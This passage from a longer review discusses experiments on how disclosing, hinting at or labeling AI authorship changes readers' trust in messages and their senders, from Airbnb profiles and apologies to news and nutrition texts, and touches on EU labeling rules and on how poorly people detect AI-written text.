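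However, participants' predictions aren't quite comparable with the measured loss of trust. Participants were asked about their view of a text that someone had written with AI help, whereas the fall of 1.4 points was in trust in the sender when AI had written everything. For a work email written with AI help, trust in JT fell by only 0.15, so participants were nearly right to predict a neutral reaction. For a social media post written with AI help, that prediction was clearly wrong. The experiment also had no group that was told nothing about AI, so Sahebi and colleagues infer the loss of trust from disclosure by comparing with readers who knew that JT had used no AI.

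Whatever its exact size, the mismatch is a practical problem for anyone who wants senders to disclose AI use. An organization could survey its staff, learn that they value disclosure and expect not to mind it, and then introduce a disclosure rule that damages the reputation of everyone who follows it. Those who ignored the rule would keep their reputations unless a colleague exposed them. Sahebi and colleagues propose telling people about the AI penalty before they read a message, to test whether knowing about this bias makes them more lenient toward a sender who discloses.

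## What hints and general reminders do to this message and the next

Readers can also hear about AI use in ways much vaguer than a disclosure. Suppose a teacher receives a thank-you letter from a student. A colleague might say it sounds a bit like ChatGPT, which is a hint about one message. The head of the school might mention that chatbots wrote some of this year's letters and students wrote the others. Or the teacher might watch a news item about people using AI to write to each other, which is a general reminder unrelated to the student.

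A teacher who already knows that students use chatbots learns nothing from the news item, so it shouldn't affect what the teacher thinks of the letter. The colleague's remark is evidence about this student, though perhaps weak evidence. The head's announcement is harder to reason about, because it makes AI use more likely for every letter and gives the teacher a reason to compare them.

### Trust in a mixed set of profiles

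Research on mixed sets is older than ChatGPT. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, ran three experiments with profiles in which Airbnb hosts introduce themselves to guests. American participants imagined that each host had offered them a place to stay. The profiles were real, 37 to 58 words long, and all written by people, so any belief that AI was involved was mistaken.

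Participants rated three statements about each host from 0 to 100: that the host keeps a clean, safe and comfortable home, would care about the guest's needs, and wouldn't intentionally harm, overcharge or scam anyone. The average of the three was the host's trust score.

In the first experiment, 389 people rated the same ten profiles. One group believed the hosts had written them. The other group was told that the site provided an AI system that wrote each profile from a little information the host typed in. This group also watched a ten-second demonstration and saw a reminder on every profile. The average trust score was 66.64 in both groups. The scale was sensitive enough to detect other differences, since five profiles that earlier readers had trusted scored 75.4 and five they had distrusted scored 57.8.

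In the second experiment, Jakesch and colleagues told 197 new participants that AI had generated some of the ten profiles and hosts had written the others, but not which or how many. Before rating a host's trustworthiness, participants placed the profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". For the five more trustworthy profiles, trust scores were about 2.5 points lower for each step toward AI, or 12.5 points lower across the whole scale. For the five less trustworthy ones, they were only 0.8 points lower per step.

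That difference resembles the results for John's texts, where an AI label hurt him only if the message had made him look good. But the second experiment can't show that suspicion caused distrust, since disliking a profile could cause both. Asking participants about AI before each rating could also have created the concern.

The third experiment dealt with both problems. Eighty other people first judged how AI-like 100 profiles seemed. Jakesch and colleagues kept the 15 most AI-like and the 15 most human-like, all about average in trustworthiness. Each of the 208 participants then rated five profiles of each kind. The averages below are calculated from the published regression results.

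| What participants heard | Trust in hosts with AI-like profiles | Trust in hosts with human-like profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 71.1 | 69.3 |
| AI wrote some, with no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 |
| AI wrote some, with a label on each profile | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| AI wrote some, with no labels, and participants guessed which before rating | 66.2 | 69.4 |

Participants slightly preferred the AI-like profiles when they thought that hosts had written every profile. All three groups that believed the set mixed host-written and AI-written profiles preferred the human-like ones. Jakesch and colleagues call this the *replicant effect*, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

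The reversal was clearest in the last two groups. In the group without labels or guessing, it was statistically significant only in an analysis that allowed for some people trusting everyone more than others do. That analysis is the better one because each participant rated both kinds of profile, but the evidence for this group, which is the most like people reading their own mail, is still weaker than for the other two.

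Uncertainty about who wrote a profile doesn't seem to cause the trust gap, because the gap was larger for people who saw labels, and so believed they knew the origin of every profile, than for people who had to wonder. This result doesn't fit the account in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which applies the replicant effect to Amazon book reviews and describes the trust penalty as specific to settings where a text's origin is uncertain. All three groups did believe that some profiles came from people and others from AI.

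### Some hosts gained what others lost

The averages suggest that the replicant effect was mostly a shift in trust from hosts with AI-like profiles to hosts with human-like ones, rather than an overall fall. Compared with participants who believed hosts had written everything, those who were told that AI had written some profiles but saw no labels trusted hosts with AI-like profiles 0.9 points less and hosts with human-like profiles 2.2 points more. Participants who saw labels trusted the first group 2.4 points less and the second 2.0 points more.

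With about 52 people in each group, chance could easily have produced any one of these four changes. The gap between the two kinds of profile is more reliable because each participant rated both. Across all ten profiles, average trust was 70.2 when participants believed hosts had written everything, 70.9 when they were told about the mixture but saw no labels, and 70.0 when they saw labels. The only larger drop, to 67.8, was among participants who had to guess each profile's origin first, and it could also be due to chance.

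It isn't certain that distrust appears *only* in a mixed set. Jakesch and colleagues never compared an all-AI set with a mixed one in the same experiment. In the first experiment, participants trusted hosts no less when they believed that AI had written every profile. But the margin of error was probably about 2.5 points either way, judging by how much people varied in the third experiment. The first experiment could therefore have missed a loss as large as the one in the third, where hosts with labeled AI profiles lost 2.4 points relative to the all-human group.

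### Why a mixture makes authorship informative

If the site writes every profile, a generated profile can't distinguish one host from another. When only some profiles are generated, a guest can reasonably assume that a host with a generated one chose to use AI, and that choice may reflect the host's character. One participant called generated profiles handy "but also a bit lazy", and wondered what else such a host would be lazy about.

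Suppose that 50 of 100 hosts are conscientious and 50 are careless, and that 10 of the conscientious hosts and 30 of the careless ones use AI to write their profiles. Then 25% of the hosts with generated profiles are conscientious (10 of 40), compared with 67% of those who wrote their own (40 of 60). If all 100 used AI, the chance that any given profile belonged to a conscientious host would be 50%.

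In the mixed case, a guest who reasons this way will think worse of 40 hosts and better of 60, but the average over all 100 is still 50%. This is roughly what happened in the third experiment, where people who were told of a mixture trusted one kind of host less than the other, but average trust did not fall.

Jakesch and colleagues put more weight on attention. They argue that when every profile has the same origin, readers have no reason to use origin as a cue, so they judge hosts by the usual social signs. When origins are mixed, readers pay attention to origin and draw strong conclusions from small hints in the text. Here the researchers rely on the Hyperpersonal Model, a theory that people communicating online read too much into the few cues a text provides.

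Attention and inference could easily work together, since a reader has to notice a fact before drawing a conclusion from it. But attention alone doesn't explain the first experiment very well. Participants in the all-AI group had watched a video about the system and saw a reminder on every profile, so they had plenty of reason to think about AI. They may have done so and concluded, correctly, that knowing about it didn't help them choose between hosts.

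An experiment could test whether people trust hosts with AI-written profiles less because they think those hosts are lazy. Participants would be told that the site had given its AI system to half the hosts at random and that those hosts had no say, so an AI-written profile would not be evidence of laziness. If participants still trusted those hosts less, the cause would have to be heightened attention or a dislike of AI text.

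The replicant effect is probably consistent with the results for Alex, even though Zhu and Molnar's readers saw one email, not a mixed set. They thought much less of Alex when they learned that a chatbot had written it, probably because they were comparing Alex with everyone who had ever sent them a thank-you note. Most of those people wrote their own, so a friend who didn't stands out. A site where AI writes every profile is unusual because AI use is the norm there.

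If this is right, the AI penalty should shrink as more people use chatbots for personal messages. But once nearly everybody generates their thank-you notes, senders will get little credit for sending one.

Later writers have used the term more loosely. Kadoma and colleagues define the replicant effect as any loss of trust between people when someone suspects AI, and list reports of it in chats, online dating and email. This broad definition leaves out the mixture of human and AI writing, which makes the original finding interesting. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* keeps the mixture, and points out that readers can suspect any title on Amazon because they can't verify where a book came from. People can suspect any message in their inbox for much the same reason.

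### Hints about a single message

In *The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity*, Cao and Li (2026) tested hints on messages where sincerity matters most. Lee describes their two preregistered experiments, which the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* published in October. In one, 546 people played an instructor on an educational platform who had received an apology from a student. In the other, 561 people played a teacher who had received a thank-you letter. Participants came from a Chinese crowdsourcing site, and most were university students aged 18 to 24.

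The message came with a clear cue that AI was involved, an ambiguous cue, or no cue. Participants found it less sincere with an ambiguous cue than with no cue, and least sincere with a clear cue.

Cao and Li measure the size of this effect with *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation in ratings that the cue accounts for, excluding variation from anything else the experimenters changed. It was 0.138 for the apology and 0.089 for the thank-you letter. By convention, 0.06 is a medium effect and 0.14 is a large one.

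On these figures, the gap between a clear cue and no cue is a Cohen's *d* of roughly 0.9 for the apology and 0.7 for the thank-you letter. This assumes that each participant saw one kind of cue, that the three groups were the same size, and that the average for the ambiguous cue lay between the other two. Both values are well below the 1.69 for Alex. That is unsurprising, because Alex's readers were told outright that a chatbot had written everything, while a cue leaves more doubt about how much AI did.

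The ambiguous cue is the closest thing in these experiments to Zhu and Molnar's highlighting, which also lowered ratings without establishing who wrote the message. But highlighting raised a possibility that applies equally to any sender, while a cue is specific to one message. A reader who notices something odd about a particular apology has some reason to think that this student used AI, so lower ratings after a cue can be reasonable even without confirmation.

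It is less clear whether a faint suspicion lowers trust in the sender less than a strong one. Cao and Li's results suggest that it does, but the third Airbnb experiment suggests that it may not. Participants in that experiment guessed each profile's origin, and their trust scores averaged 78.3 for hosts whose profiles they called definitely human-written and 61.7 for those they called definitely AI-generated. Trust had already reached its lowest level at the fourth point on the six-point scale, where participants only just leaned toward AI, so a reader who thinks "probably AI" may judge a sender as harshly as one who is sure.

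This would be a problem for the formula that gave an implied probability of 19% for Alex, because it assumes that trust falls in proportion to suspicion. But the evidence comes from only about 50 people, and they may have called a profile AI-generated because they already disliked the host.

With video, the hint can be part of the message, because the viewer can see that the other person is using an avatar. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, tested AI retouching, replaced backgrounds and avatars in two experiments with 2,000 participants. AI-mediated video lowered trust between people and made them less confident in their judgments. However, replacing a face with an avatar removes more information than using a chatbot to tidy a paragraph.

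### From a general reminder to the next message

Cao and Li also tested whether a general reminder about AI affects how people read a message with no sign of AI use. Before the experiment, some participants watched a 90-second video about the use of AI in everyday conversation. They later read a second message with no AI cue.

Those who had seen the video were more suspicious of that second message, according to Lee, and their suspicion lowered their ratings of its sincerity. In the thank-you experiment, suspicion also ended up lowering their willingness to return the gratitude. The proposed chain is:

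general reminder → suspicion of a later message → lower sincerity → less willingness to reciprocate

Lee reports the last step only for the thank-you letter. That may be because an apology calls for a different response. An instructor who receives one has to decide whether to forgive the student and has no favor to return.

Zhu and Molnar's experiment left open whether general talk about chatbots does any harm when nobody mentions the sender. Cao and Li's video didn't mention the sender, and people who watched it still became more suspicious, so a general reminder can apparently raise suspicion on its own.

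Participants had already judged one message before they read the second, and for some of them that first message contained a cue. Seeing an apology with obvious signs of AI is itself a reminder that people use AI for apologies. The cleanest test of the video therefore includes only participants whose first message had no cue, and compares those who watched the video with those who didn't.

If participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, as is usual in an experiment, then the video caused the rise in suspicion. The later links in the chain are only correlations, like those in Zhu and Molnar's mediation analysis. Finding the letter gushing, for example, could have led a participant to suspect AI, doubt the student's sincerity and feel little wish to respond.

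Effects also shrink as they pass along a chain like this one. In a made-up example using seven-point scales, the video raises suspicion by 1 point, each point of suspicion lowers sincerity by 0.4 points, and each point of sincerity raises willingness to reciprocate by 0.5 points. The video then lowers willingness by 1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 points. So a reminder could make people noticeably more suspicious but hardly change how they treat the sender.

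Participants may also have guessed what the experiment was about, since some watched a video on AI just before judging messages. Cao and Li could reduce this problem by showing the video in a seemingly unrelated survey.

Lee concludes from the carry-over that as AI becomes more common, people will question whether AI wrote even a sincere apology that someone wrote unaided. This could happen, but the effect of a reminder given a few minutes earlier is weak evidence for it. Zhu and Molnar's American participants had surely seen a lot of news about chatbots by late 2024, and nearly half had used one to write or edit a message within the previous two weeks. If every reminder had a lasting effect, they should have been very suspicious, yet those who were told nothing showed no sign of suspicion.

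So either the effect fades quickly, or only a reminder about personal messages produces it. Cao and Li's participants were also young Chinese students playing teachers, and they read the messages about two years later, so culture, age or the passage of time could explain part of the contrast. Researchers could easily measure how long the suspicion lasts by showing people the video a day or a week before they read the message.

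A general reminder about AI can harm different senders than a notice that some messages in a set are AI-written. In the Airbnb experiments, participants could compare ten profiles and judge which were more likely to be AI-written, and hosts whose profiles sounded human lost no trust. Someone who has just watched a video about AI and then opens a single letter has no others to compare it with, so they suspect whoever wrote it. If a university reminds its staff that students use chatbots, staff may have less trust in the next student who sends a sincere apology.

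### A study of text messages that found no effect

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Diamond, 2024) seems to contradict much of this. Diamond, at the University of Cambridge, asked 26 volunteers to read 18 casual text messages on subjects such as films, gossip, recommendations and plans to meet. Each participant saw six messages with a notice that AI had helped to write them, six with a notice that it hadn't and six with no notice. The assignment was random, with one message of each kind per topic.

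The notices were definite, so the study tested disclosure rather than a hint that AI *may* have been involved. Every participant saw some messages written with AI help and some without. According to Jakesch and colleagues, a label should do harm in this kind of mixed set.

Participants rated each message from 0 to 10 for positive tone, clarity and how well the writer had conveyed the intended meaning. Messages labeled as written without AI scored higher than those labeled as AI-assisted, by 0.06 points for tone, 0.33 for clarity and 0.29 for conveying intent. Messages with no notice scored slightly lower than those labeled as AI-assisted for tone and slightly higher for clarity and conveying intent. None of these differences was statistically significant.

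The choice of questions is probably the main reason for the null result. Tone and clarity are properties of the text, so someone who learns that AI helped with a message about meeting on Friday has no reason to find it less clear, whatever they think of the friend who sent it. Even the question about intent was about how well the writer communicated, not whether the writer was sincere. Diamond's participants could have thought less of every AI user in the survey without this showing up in their answers.

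Joos and colleagues contrast the labeled Airbnb profiles studied by Jakesch and colleagues with a larger experiment by Li and Yang (2024), and conclude that the effect of disclosure isn't settled. Li and Yang labeled both AI-generated misinformation and human-written content as AI-generated and found no significant change in perceived accuracy or credibility. Here too, different measures may explain the disagreement, since Li and Yang asked whether people believed the content and Jakesch and colleagues asked whether they trusted the host.

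Diamond had only 26 people, but each rated 18 messages, so there were 468 ratings for each question. The margins of error were about half a point either way, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. A penalty as large as the one for John's thank-you text (*d* of about 0.9) would have been obvious, but one as small as JT's for a work email written with AI help (0.2) could easily have gone unnoticed.

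Diamond also analyzed the ratings as if each came from a different person, though every participant saw all three kinds of notice. Accounting for some people giving higher ratings than others would probably have narrowed the margins of error, as it did for Jakesch and colleagues. The more serious weakness is that Diamond found the 26 participants by word of mouth and on Discord, a chat platform, and most were university students in science and technology, who may be unusually relaxed about AI.

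The kind of message probably contributed too. Unlike a thank-you note or an apology, a text about a television show expresses little feeling, so an AI notice gives readers little to doubt. Diamond's notices also described AI as helping, which readers seem to mind less than AI writing the whole message.

Some participants may have ignored the notices. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, describes a German experiment in which only about 42% of people who read an AI-labeled text reported that it had mentioned a source.

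Diamond suggests another explanation, that chatbots had become so common by 2024 that everyday life resembled the all-AI set in the first Airbnb experiment. This is hard to believe because the survey told participants that some of the messages had involved no AI, and Zhu and Molnar found a very large penalty in November 2024.

Diamond concludes that developers can build AI writing aids for text messages without harming recipients' perceptions, but the results support this only for perceptions of the messages, not of the sender. The conclusion would be good news for people who are reluctant to write because of anxiety or depression, but someone who worries about texting a friend presumably cares more about what the friend will think of them. Adding one question about how much the sender seems to care would directly test whether the aids affect how recipients see the sender.

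The table sets these results side by side.

| Researchers | What readers heard | What the researchers measured | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, first experiment | AI wrote every host's profile | Trust in the host | Nothing measurable |
| Jakesch and colleagues, third experiment, no labels | AI wrote some of the profiles | Trust in the host | AI-like profiles lost ground to human-like ones; average trust hardly moved |
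| Jakesch and colleagues, third experiment, labels | AI wrote these profiles and hosts wrote those | Trust in the host | The same pattern, with a wider gap |
| Cao and Li, first message | A clear or ambiguous cue that AI was involved | Sincerity | Sincerity fell, and fell further with a clearer cue |
| Cao and Li, later message | People use AI in everyday conversation | Suspicion, sincerity and, for thanks, willingness to reciprocate | Suspicion rose, and greater suspicion went with lower ratings on the rest |
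| Diamond | AI did, or did not, help with this message | Tone, clarity and conveying intent | No significant difference |

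## When an AI label is overlooked or changes little

A label can change a reader's judgment only if the reader notices it, understands it and thinks it relevant. Just before readers judged Alex, the survey told them that a chatbot had written Alex's email, so they could hardly miss it. Many labels are easier to overlook, such as a line of small print under a text. Even readers who notice that AI wrote a soup recipe may not care, since the soup will taste the same.

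### A note under a nutrition text

König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, tested an easily missed label on 774 German adults. Each participant read a short text about diets, supplements or snacks, written by ChatGPT and checked by a nutritional scientist. For about half the participants, a one-sentence note directly below the text named ChatGPT, "an artificial intelligence", as its author. The others saw no source.

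Participants rated the text from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | No source | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 5.21 |
| Interest | 4.76 | 4.66 |
| Ease of understanding | 5.66 | 5.61 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.47 | 4.38 |
| Willingness to share it | 3.61 | 3.65 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in trustworthiness came closest (*d* = 0.14), and it became significant when the researchers added back 54 people who had asked them not to use their answers.

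Only 159 of the 383 people in the label group (about 42%) later recalled that the text had mentioned who wrote it, and 135 of those 159 (35% of the group) could name AI as the author. But the question came after the ratings and a writing task, so some people may have noticed the label and then forgotten it. Participants also expected questions about the text, which gave them a reason to concentrate on the nutrition advice.

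People may pay little attention to sources in general. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of six websites. Three sites offered AI-written content, as ChatGPT does, and three offered human-written content, as Wikipedia does. In a surprise test, participants recognized most of the statements but hardly ever remembered which site each one came from.

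Someone who forgets which site a statement came from may still remember that it was an AI site, and will then tend to guess another AI site. From participants' wrong guesses, Metzger and colleagues estimated that those who had forgotten the site remembered its type 12% of the time for human-written statements and 0% for AI-written ones. This fits the idea that people don't sort what they read into human and AI writing unless prompted. But participants remembered so little about the sites that they may have ignored all of them.

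### How missed labels hide an effect

A label that most readers miss can seem harmless even if it affects those who notice it. Suppose 42% of readers notice a label and lower their ratings by 0.5 standard deviations, while everyone else's ratings stay the same. The group's average then falls by 0.42 × 0.5, or 0.21 standard deviations. Researchers need about 64 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5, but about 360 for a difference of 0.21, so a small experiment would probably miss the effect.

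The same arithmetic works in reverse. The nutrition label lowered trustworthiness by 0.14 standard deviations on average. If that whole drop came from the 35% who could name AI as the author, their ratings fell by 0.14 ÷ 0.35, or 0.4. The confidence interval for this figure runs from about zero to 0.8. König and colleagues conclude that a source rarely influences readers' evaluations even when they recognize it, but their data are also compatible with a medium-sized penalty among people who noticed the label. (If some of the others had noticed it and then forgotten, the drop per person who noticed would be smaller than 0.4.)

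Skipping this calculation and looking only at the ratings of people who noticed the label undoes the randomization. Random assignment makes the labeled and unlabeled groups alike on average, so a difference between them must come from the label or from chance. But people weren't randomly assigned to notice the label. Participants with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to name AI as the author, and they might judge a nutrition text differently from other participants even without a label. The unlabeled group contained the same kinds of people, but researchers can't tell which of them would have noticed a label.

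The answers about sharing show how comparing people who noticed the label with those who missed it can mislead. In the label group, willingness to share averaged 3.34 among people who could name AI as the author and 3.83 among the rest, a statistically significant difference. The label probably didn't cause this whole half-point gap, because the unlabeled group averaged 3.61. A label can't make people who never saw it more willing to share a text, so those who missed it were probably more willing to begin with, unless the difference between 3.83 and 3.61 was due to chance.

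If the unlabeled group had the same mix of people, and the 65% who would have missed a label also averaged 3.83, the other 35% must have averaged about 3.2 for the whole group to average 3.61. In the labeled group, people who noticed the label averaged slightly more, at 3.34. So these figures are no evidence that the label made anyone less willing to share the text.

People usually leave out the label when they pass on what they have read. Participants were asked to draft a WhatsApp message telling a friend about the nutrition text, and only 17 of the 569 who wrote one mentioned AI. König and colleagues at one point describe this 3% as a share of the people who noticed the label, but Hedrih correctly reports that the 569 came from both groups, and about half of them had seen no label. If the participants who could name AI as the source wrote messages as often as everyone else, about 99 of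 them wrote one, and up to 17% of those mentioned AI. Even then, most of their friends would have received AI-written advice without being told that it came from AI.

### Advice and stories

If people overlook a label, researchers can make it more prominent, as Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) did for the second of two experiments in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. The experiments used texts advising a friend facing a breakup, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five texts from 1 to 5. Participants were told either that people had written all five or that AI had, regardless of the texts' real origin, except for some in the first experiment who were told nothing about the author.

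The first experiment reminded participants of the supposed author three times. The second showed the reminder on every page, next to a picture of a person or a robot. After exclusions, 641 people remained in the first experiment and 500 in the second.

In both experiments, participants thought GPT-4's advice was better than the human advice, whichever label it had. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered quality ratings by about 0.17 points in the first experiment, which was not statistically significant, and by a statistically significant 0.31 points in the second. In the second experiment, the AI label also lowered ratings of how much the author seemed to share the friend's emotions, from 3.41 to 3.08. This drop is surprisingly small, since many people presumably doubt that a chatbot has emotions to share.

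A small penalty for AI labels is more likely than none, although Festor and colleagues call the evidence of bias against them limited. In the first experiment, advice with an AI label had the lowest average on all four ratings, whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it. In the second, the label lowered all four ratings. All four drops were significant at the usual 5% threshold, but only two were significant at the researchers' stricter 1% threshold.

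The first experiment also shows how exclusions can unbalance groups. The researchers removed 288 people who couldn't correctly recall what they had heard about the author. If the three groups started out equal in size, about 86% of those told that AI wrote the advice recalled this correctly, compared with 70% of those told that people wrote it and 50% of those told nothing. AI authorship was evidently easier to remember, so the participants who remained in the other two groups may have been more attentive, on average, than those in the AI group. The comparison is therefore no longer fully randomized.

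The 16 experiments on creative writing described by the University of Michigan seem to contradict the advice experiments. On average, disclosing that AI had written a piece lowered evaluations by 6.2%. Berg and colleagues, who ran the experiments, also tried changing a story's perspective and making the AI seem more human, but neither reliably reduced the penalty, which Berg called "sticky".

The two sets of results are closer than their summaries suggest. The average quality rating fell by about 4.4% in the first advice experiment and by 7.9%, from 3.91 to 3.60, in the second. The drop for creative writing was between the two. Berg and colleagues had 27,000 participants, enough to firmly establish a small effect, while Festor and colleagues had a few hundred in each experiment. The words "persistent" and "limited" in the summaries therefore reflect the strength of the evidence more than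 the size of the penalty.

Readers can also like AI writing and still rate it lower because they think AI wrote it. Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA*, an article in the Spanish trade press, describes a study in which more than 2,500 participants found ChatGPT's stories better and more absorbing than stories by people, but gave lower ratings when they believed AI had written what they read. Festor and colleagues found much the same for advice, where the quality of the text mattered more than the label.

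### News and political arguments

For news, the best recent summary is a review by Licenji and Hoxha (2026), *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*. They searched two research databases in February 2026 and included 47 studies. Most results showed no difference in credibility or trust between news attributed to AI and news attributed to people. Any differences usually depended on other factors, such as the topic, how much readers already trusted the news, or whether a person had overseen the work.

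Only ten of the studies tested a disclosure of AI use, rather than naming AI or a person as the author. Most of these also found no effect, or an effect only under certain conditions. Licenji and Hoxha report that readers seemed more skeptical when a disclosure implied full automation and didn't mention that anyone was accountable for the result.

Licenji and Hoxha did not pool the studies' numbers, so their review can't rule out a small drop in trust. If an AI label lowers trust by 0.2 standard deviations, about seven in ten experiments with 100 people in each group would find no significant difference.

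In a much larger experiment, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, made to look like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as its author. The label lowered ratings of accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in online news. The survey had no question about whether people noticed the label, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

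Before the article, Wang and colleagues also reminded half of the participants that generative AI can produce human-like writing and that news media had started to use it. The label lowered accuracy ratings by roughly 0.24 points without the reminder and by only about 0.08 points with it, although the researchers had expected the reminder to make the label more harmful.

They suggest that the reminder made AI use seem normal, so the label was less of a shock. That is plausible for a survey in mid-2024, when 53% of respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. But this was one of several tests, and the result went against the prediction, so the test needs repeating. The result doesn't conflict with the harm that highlighting did to Alex, because this reminder was about news organizations in general and the label made clear who had written the article.

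A label can also fail to matter even when people notice and believe it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tests whether labels weaken political arguments. According to another article by Hedrih, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (2026), more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies in a survey experiment, and the messages shifted their views by almost ten percentage points. Labels attributing a message to AI or to a human expert made no difference to this shift, although most participants believed the labels. One possible reason is that readers can weigh a policy argument, such as one for paying student athletes, without knowing who made it.

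### Purpose, outcome or prominence?

Label prominence probably explains part of the variation. Most people in the nutrition experiment couldn't recall the author, and the penalty in the advice experiments was larger when the label appeared on every page, though the difference could be due to chance. But prominence can't explain why political messages still persuaded people who believed the labels.

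The evidence that a text's purpose matters is weaker. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment on creative writing in which 3,590 people judged a text either as art or on qualities such as coherence and logic. Both groups marked the text down, although the second group should have minded AI less if readers object to it only when they want self-expression. This test isn't decisive, because the second group was still reading creative writing. JT lost less trust for using AI help with a work email than with a social media post, which suggests that purpose can matter when readers are judging a sender.

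The effect of an AI label seems to depend most on what researchers measure. Wang and colleagues used the same article and label for every question, and accuracy ratings fell but support for the policy didn't. Similarly, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes research in which readers found news articles with an AI label less trustworthy but still considered them accurate and fair. The largest drops come from experiments that asked about a sender. The table gives each drop as a percentage of the scale's full range.

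| Researchers | Text | What readers rated | Drop with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | Nutrition information | Trustworthiness of the text | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | Accuracy | 4% |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Relationship advice | Quality | 4% |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Relationship advice | Quality | 8% |
| Khadpe and colleagues | John's thanks and apology | Warmth of the sender | 14% and 18% |
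| Sahebi and colleagues | JT's message, written entirely by AI | Trust in the sender | 24% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, since some experiments compared AI with a human author and others with no label. Still, the drops for senders are clearly larger than the rest. One reason may be that nobody in the first four experiments presented AI's words as their own. When a label names AI as the author of a nutrition text, readers have no sender to judge as lazy. Weak effects on information and news are therefore poor evidence that people could safely label their thank-you notes as AI-written.

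A more detailed label may not help either. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research on news disclosures that covered human oversight and accountability as well as AI use. Readers said they preferred the detail and checked sources more because of it, but it also reduced their trust and their subscriptions. This is hard to reconcile with Licenji and Hoxha's suggestion that readers are more skeptical when a disclosure leaves out oversight. Perhaps a long disclosure reassures people about oversight but also makes them think more about AI.

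### What labeling rules cover

Much of this research anticipates laws that require labels. Wang and colleagues worded their labels to comply with Chinese and European rules and with a bill in the US Congress. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Union's AI Act starts requiring clear disclosure of synthetic content.

These duties, set out in Article 50 of the Act, don't require people to label private messages, so changing the starting date wouldn't affect those messages. For text, the duty to disclose AI use covers only what is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty also falls only on "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Alex's thank-you note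 is outside the rule on both grounds. Applying for a job is less clearly a personal activity, but a cover letter isn't published to inform the public.

Two other duties in Article 50 are more relevant to private messages. People who deal directly with an AI system must generally be able to find out that it is AI. This applies to a customer-service chatbot, but not to a person who pastes a chatbot's words into an email. Providers of text generators must also mark the output so that software can detect it, unless the tool only assists with standard editing. A generated apology could therefore carry a hidden mark, if the mark survives copying and rewriting. The recipient would see a warning only if their email program checked for the mark and displayed one.

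Labels on public texts could also change how people read private ones. Wang and colleagues mention the risk that readers will trust unlabeled inaccurate content too much because they assume a person wrote it. If labels became routine on news sites, readers might start to take the lack of a label on a thank-you note as a sign that the sender wrote it, even though the sender didn't have to add one.

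## What makes readers suspicious when nobody mentions AI

Private messages seldom carry a label about AI use, so readers who suspect AI usually do so without being prompted. When Zhu and Molnar told readers nothing about AI, those readers showed no sign of suspecting it, but other people sometimes do. Clients of a crisis helpline ask whether the counselor is a bot, Amazon customers complain that AI wrote a gardening guide, and teachers accuse students of handing in generated essays.

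Readers may suspect AI because of a message's wording, the sender's behavior in a conversation, the stakes, or something in their own past. Researchers have studied wording most, but they usually ask people outright whether AI wrote a text. Their results show what people look for when asked, which may differ from what makes them suspicious when nobody mentions AI.

### Signs of AI in the wording

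Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or AI had written short self-descriptions. Some came from real profiles for jobs, dating and home rentals, and language models older than ChatGPT wrote the rest. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Paying them for correct answers didn't help (51.6%), and neither did immediate feedback (51.2%).

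Still, they agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by chance, because they shared some ideas about how AI writes, many of which were wrong. The percentages below are changes in the odds.

| Feature of the profile | Readers' guesses | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI 10.5% more likely | AI 23% more likely |
| Repetition | AI 8% more likely | AI 47% more likely |
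| Grammar mistakes | AI 5% more likely | AI 15% less likely |
| Long words or rare word pairs | AI more likely | AI less likely |
| "I" and "my", or talk of family | AI less likely | No clear link |

If people had relied only on nonsense and repetition, they could have been right 58.8% of the time. In the other three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues selected AI-generated profiles that matched readers' ideas of human writing. Readers took these for human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people.

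Chatbots now produce much less nonsense, so one of the few useful signs of AI writing has probably faded. Ordinary readers still do little better than chance. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues had 214 people judge texts in ten genres. The participants were correct about 59% of the time, with a slight tendency to answer "human". *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) analyzes 2,318 judgments of news texts and concludes that readers can't tell whether AI wrote them.

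*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Readers did significantly better than chance at spotting AI-generated text in only 2 of 24 sets of results. This count understates how well readers did, because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each one read. In one study, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy program spotted generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with only two readers, the result could not count as significantly better than chance by this method.

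### People who write with AI

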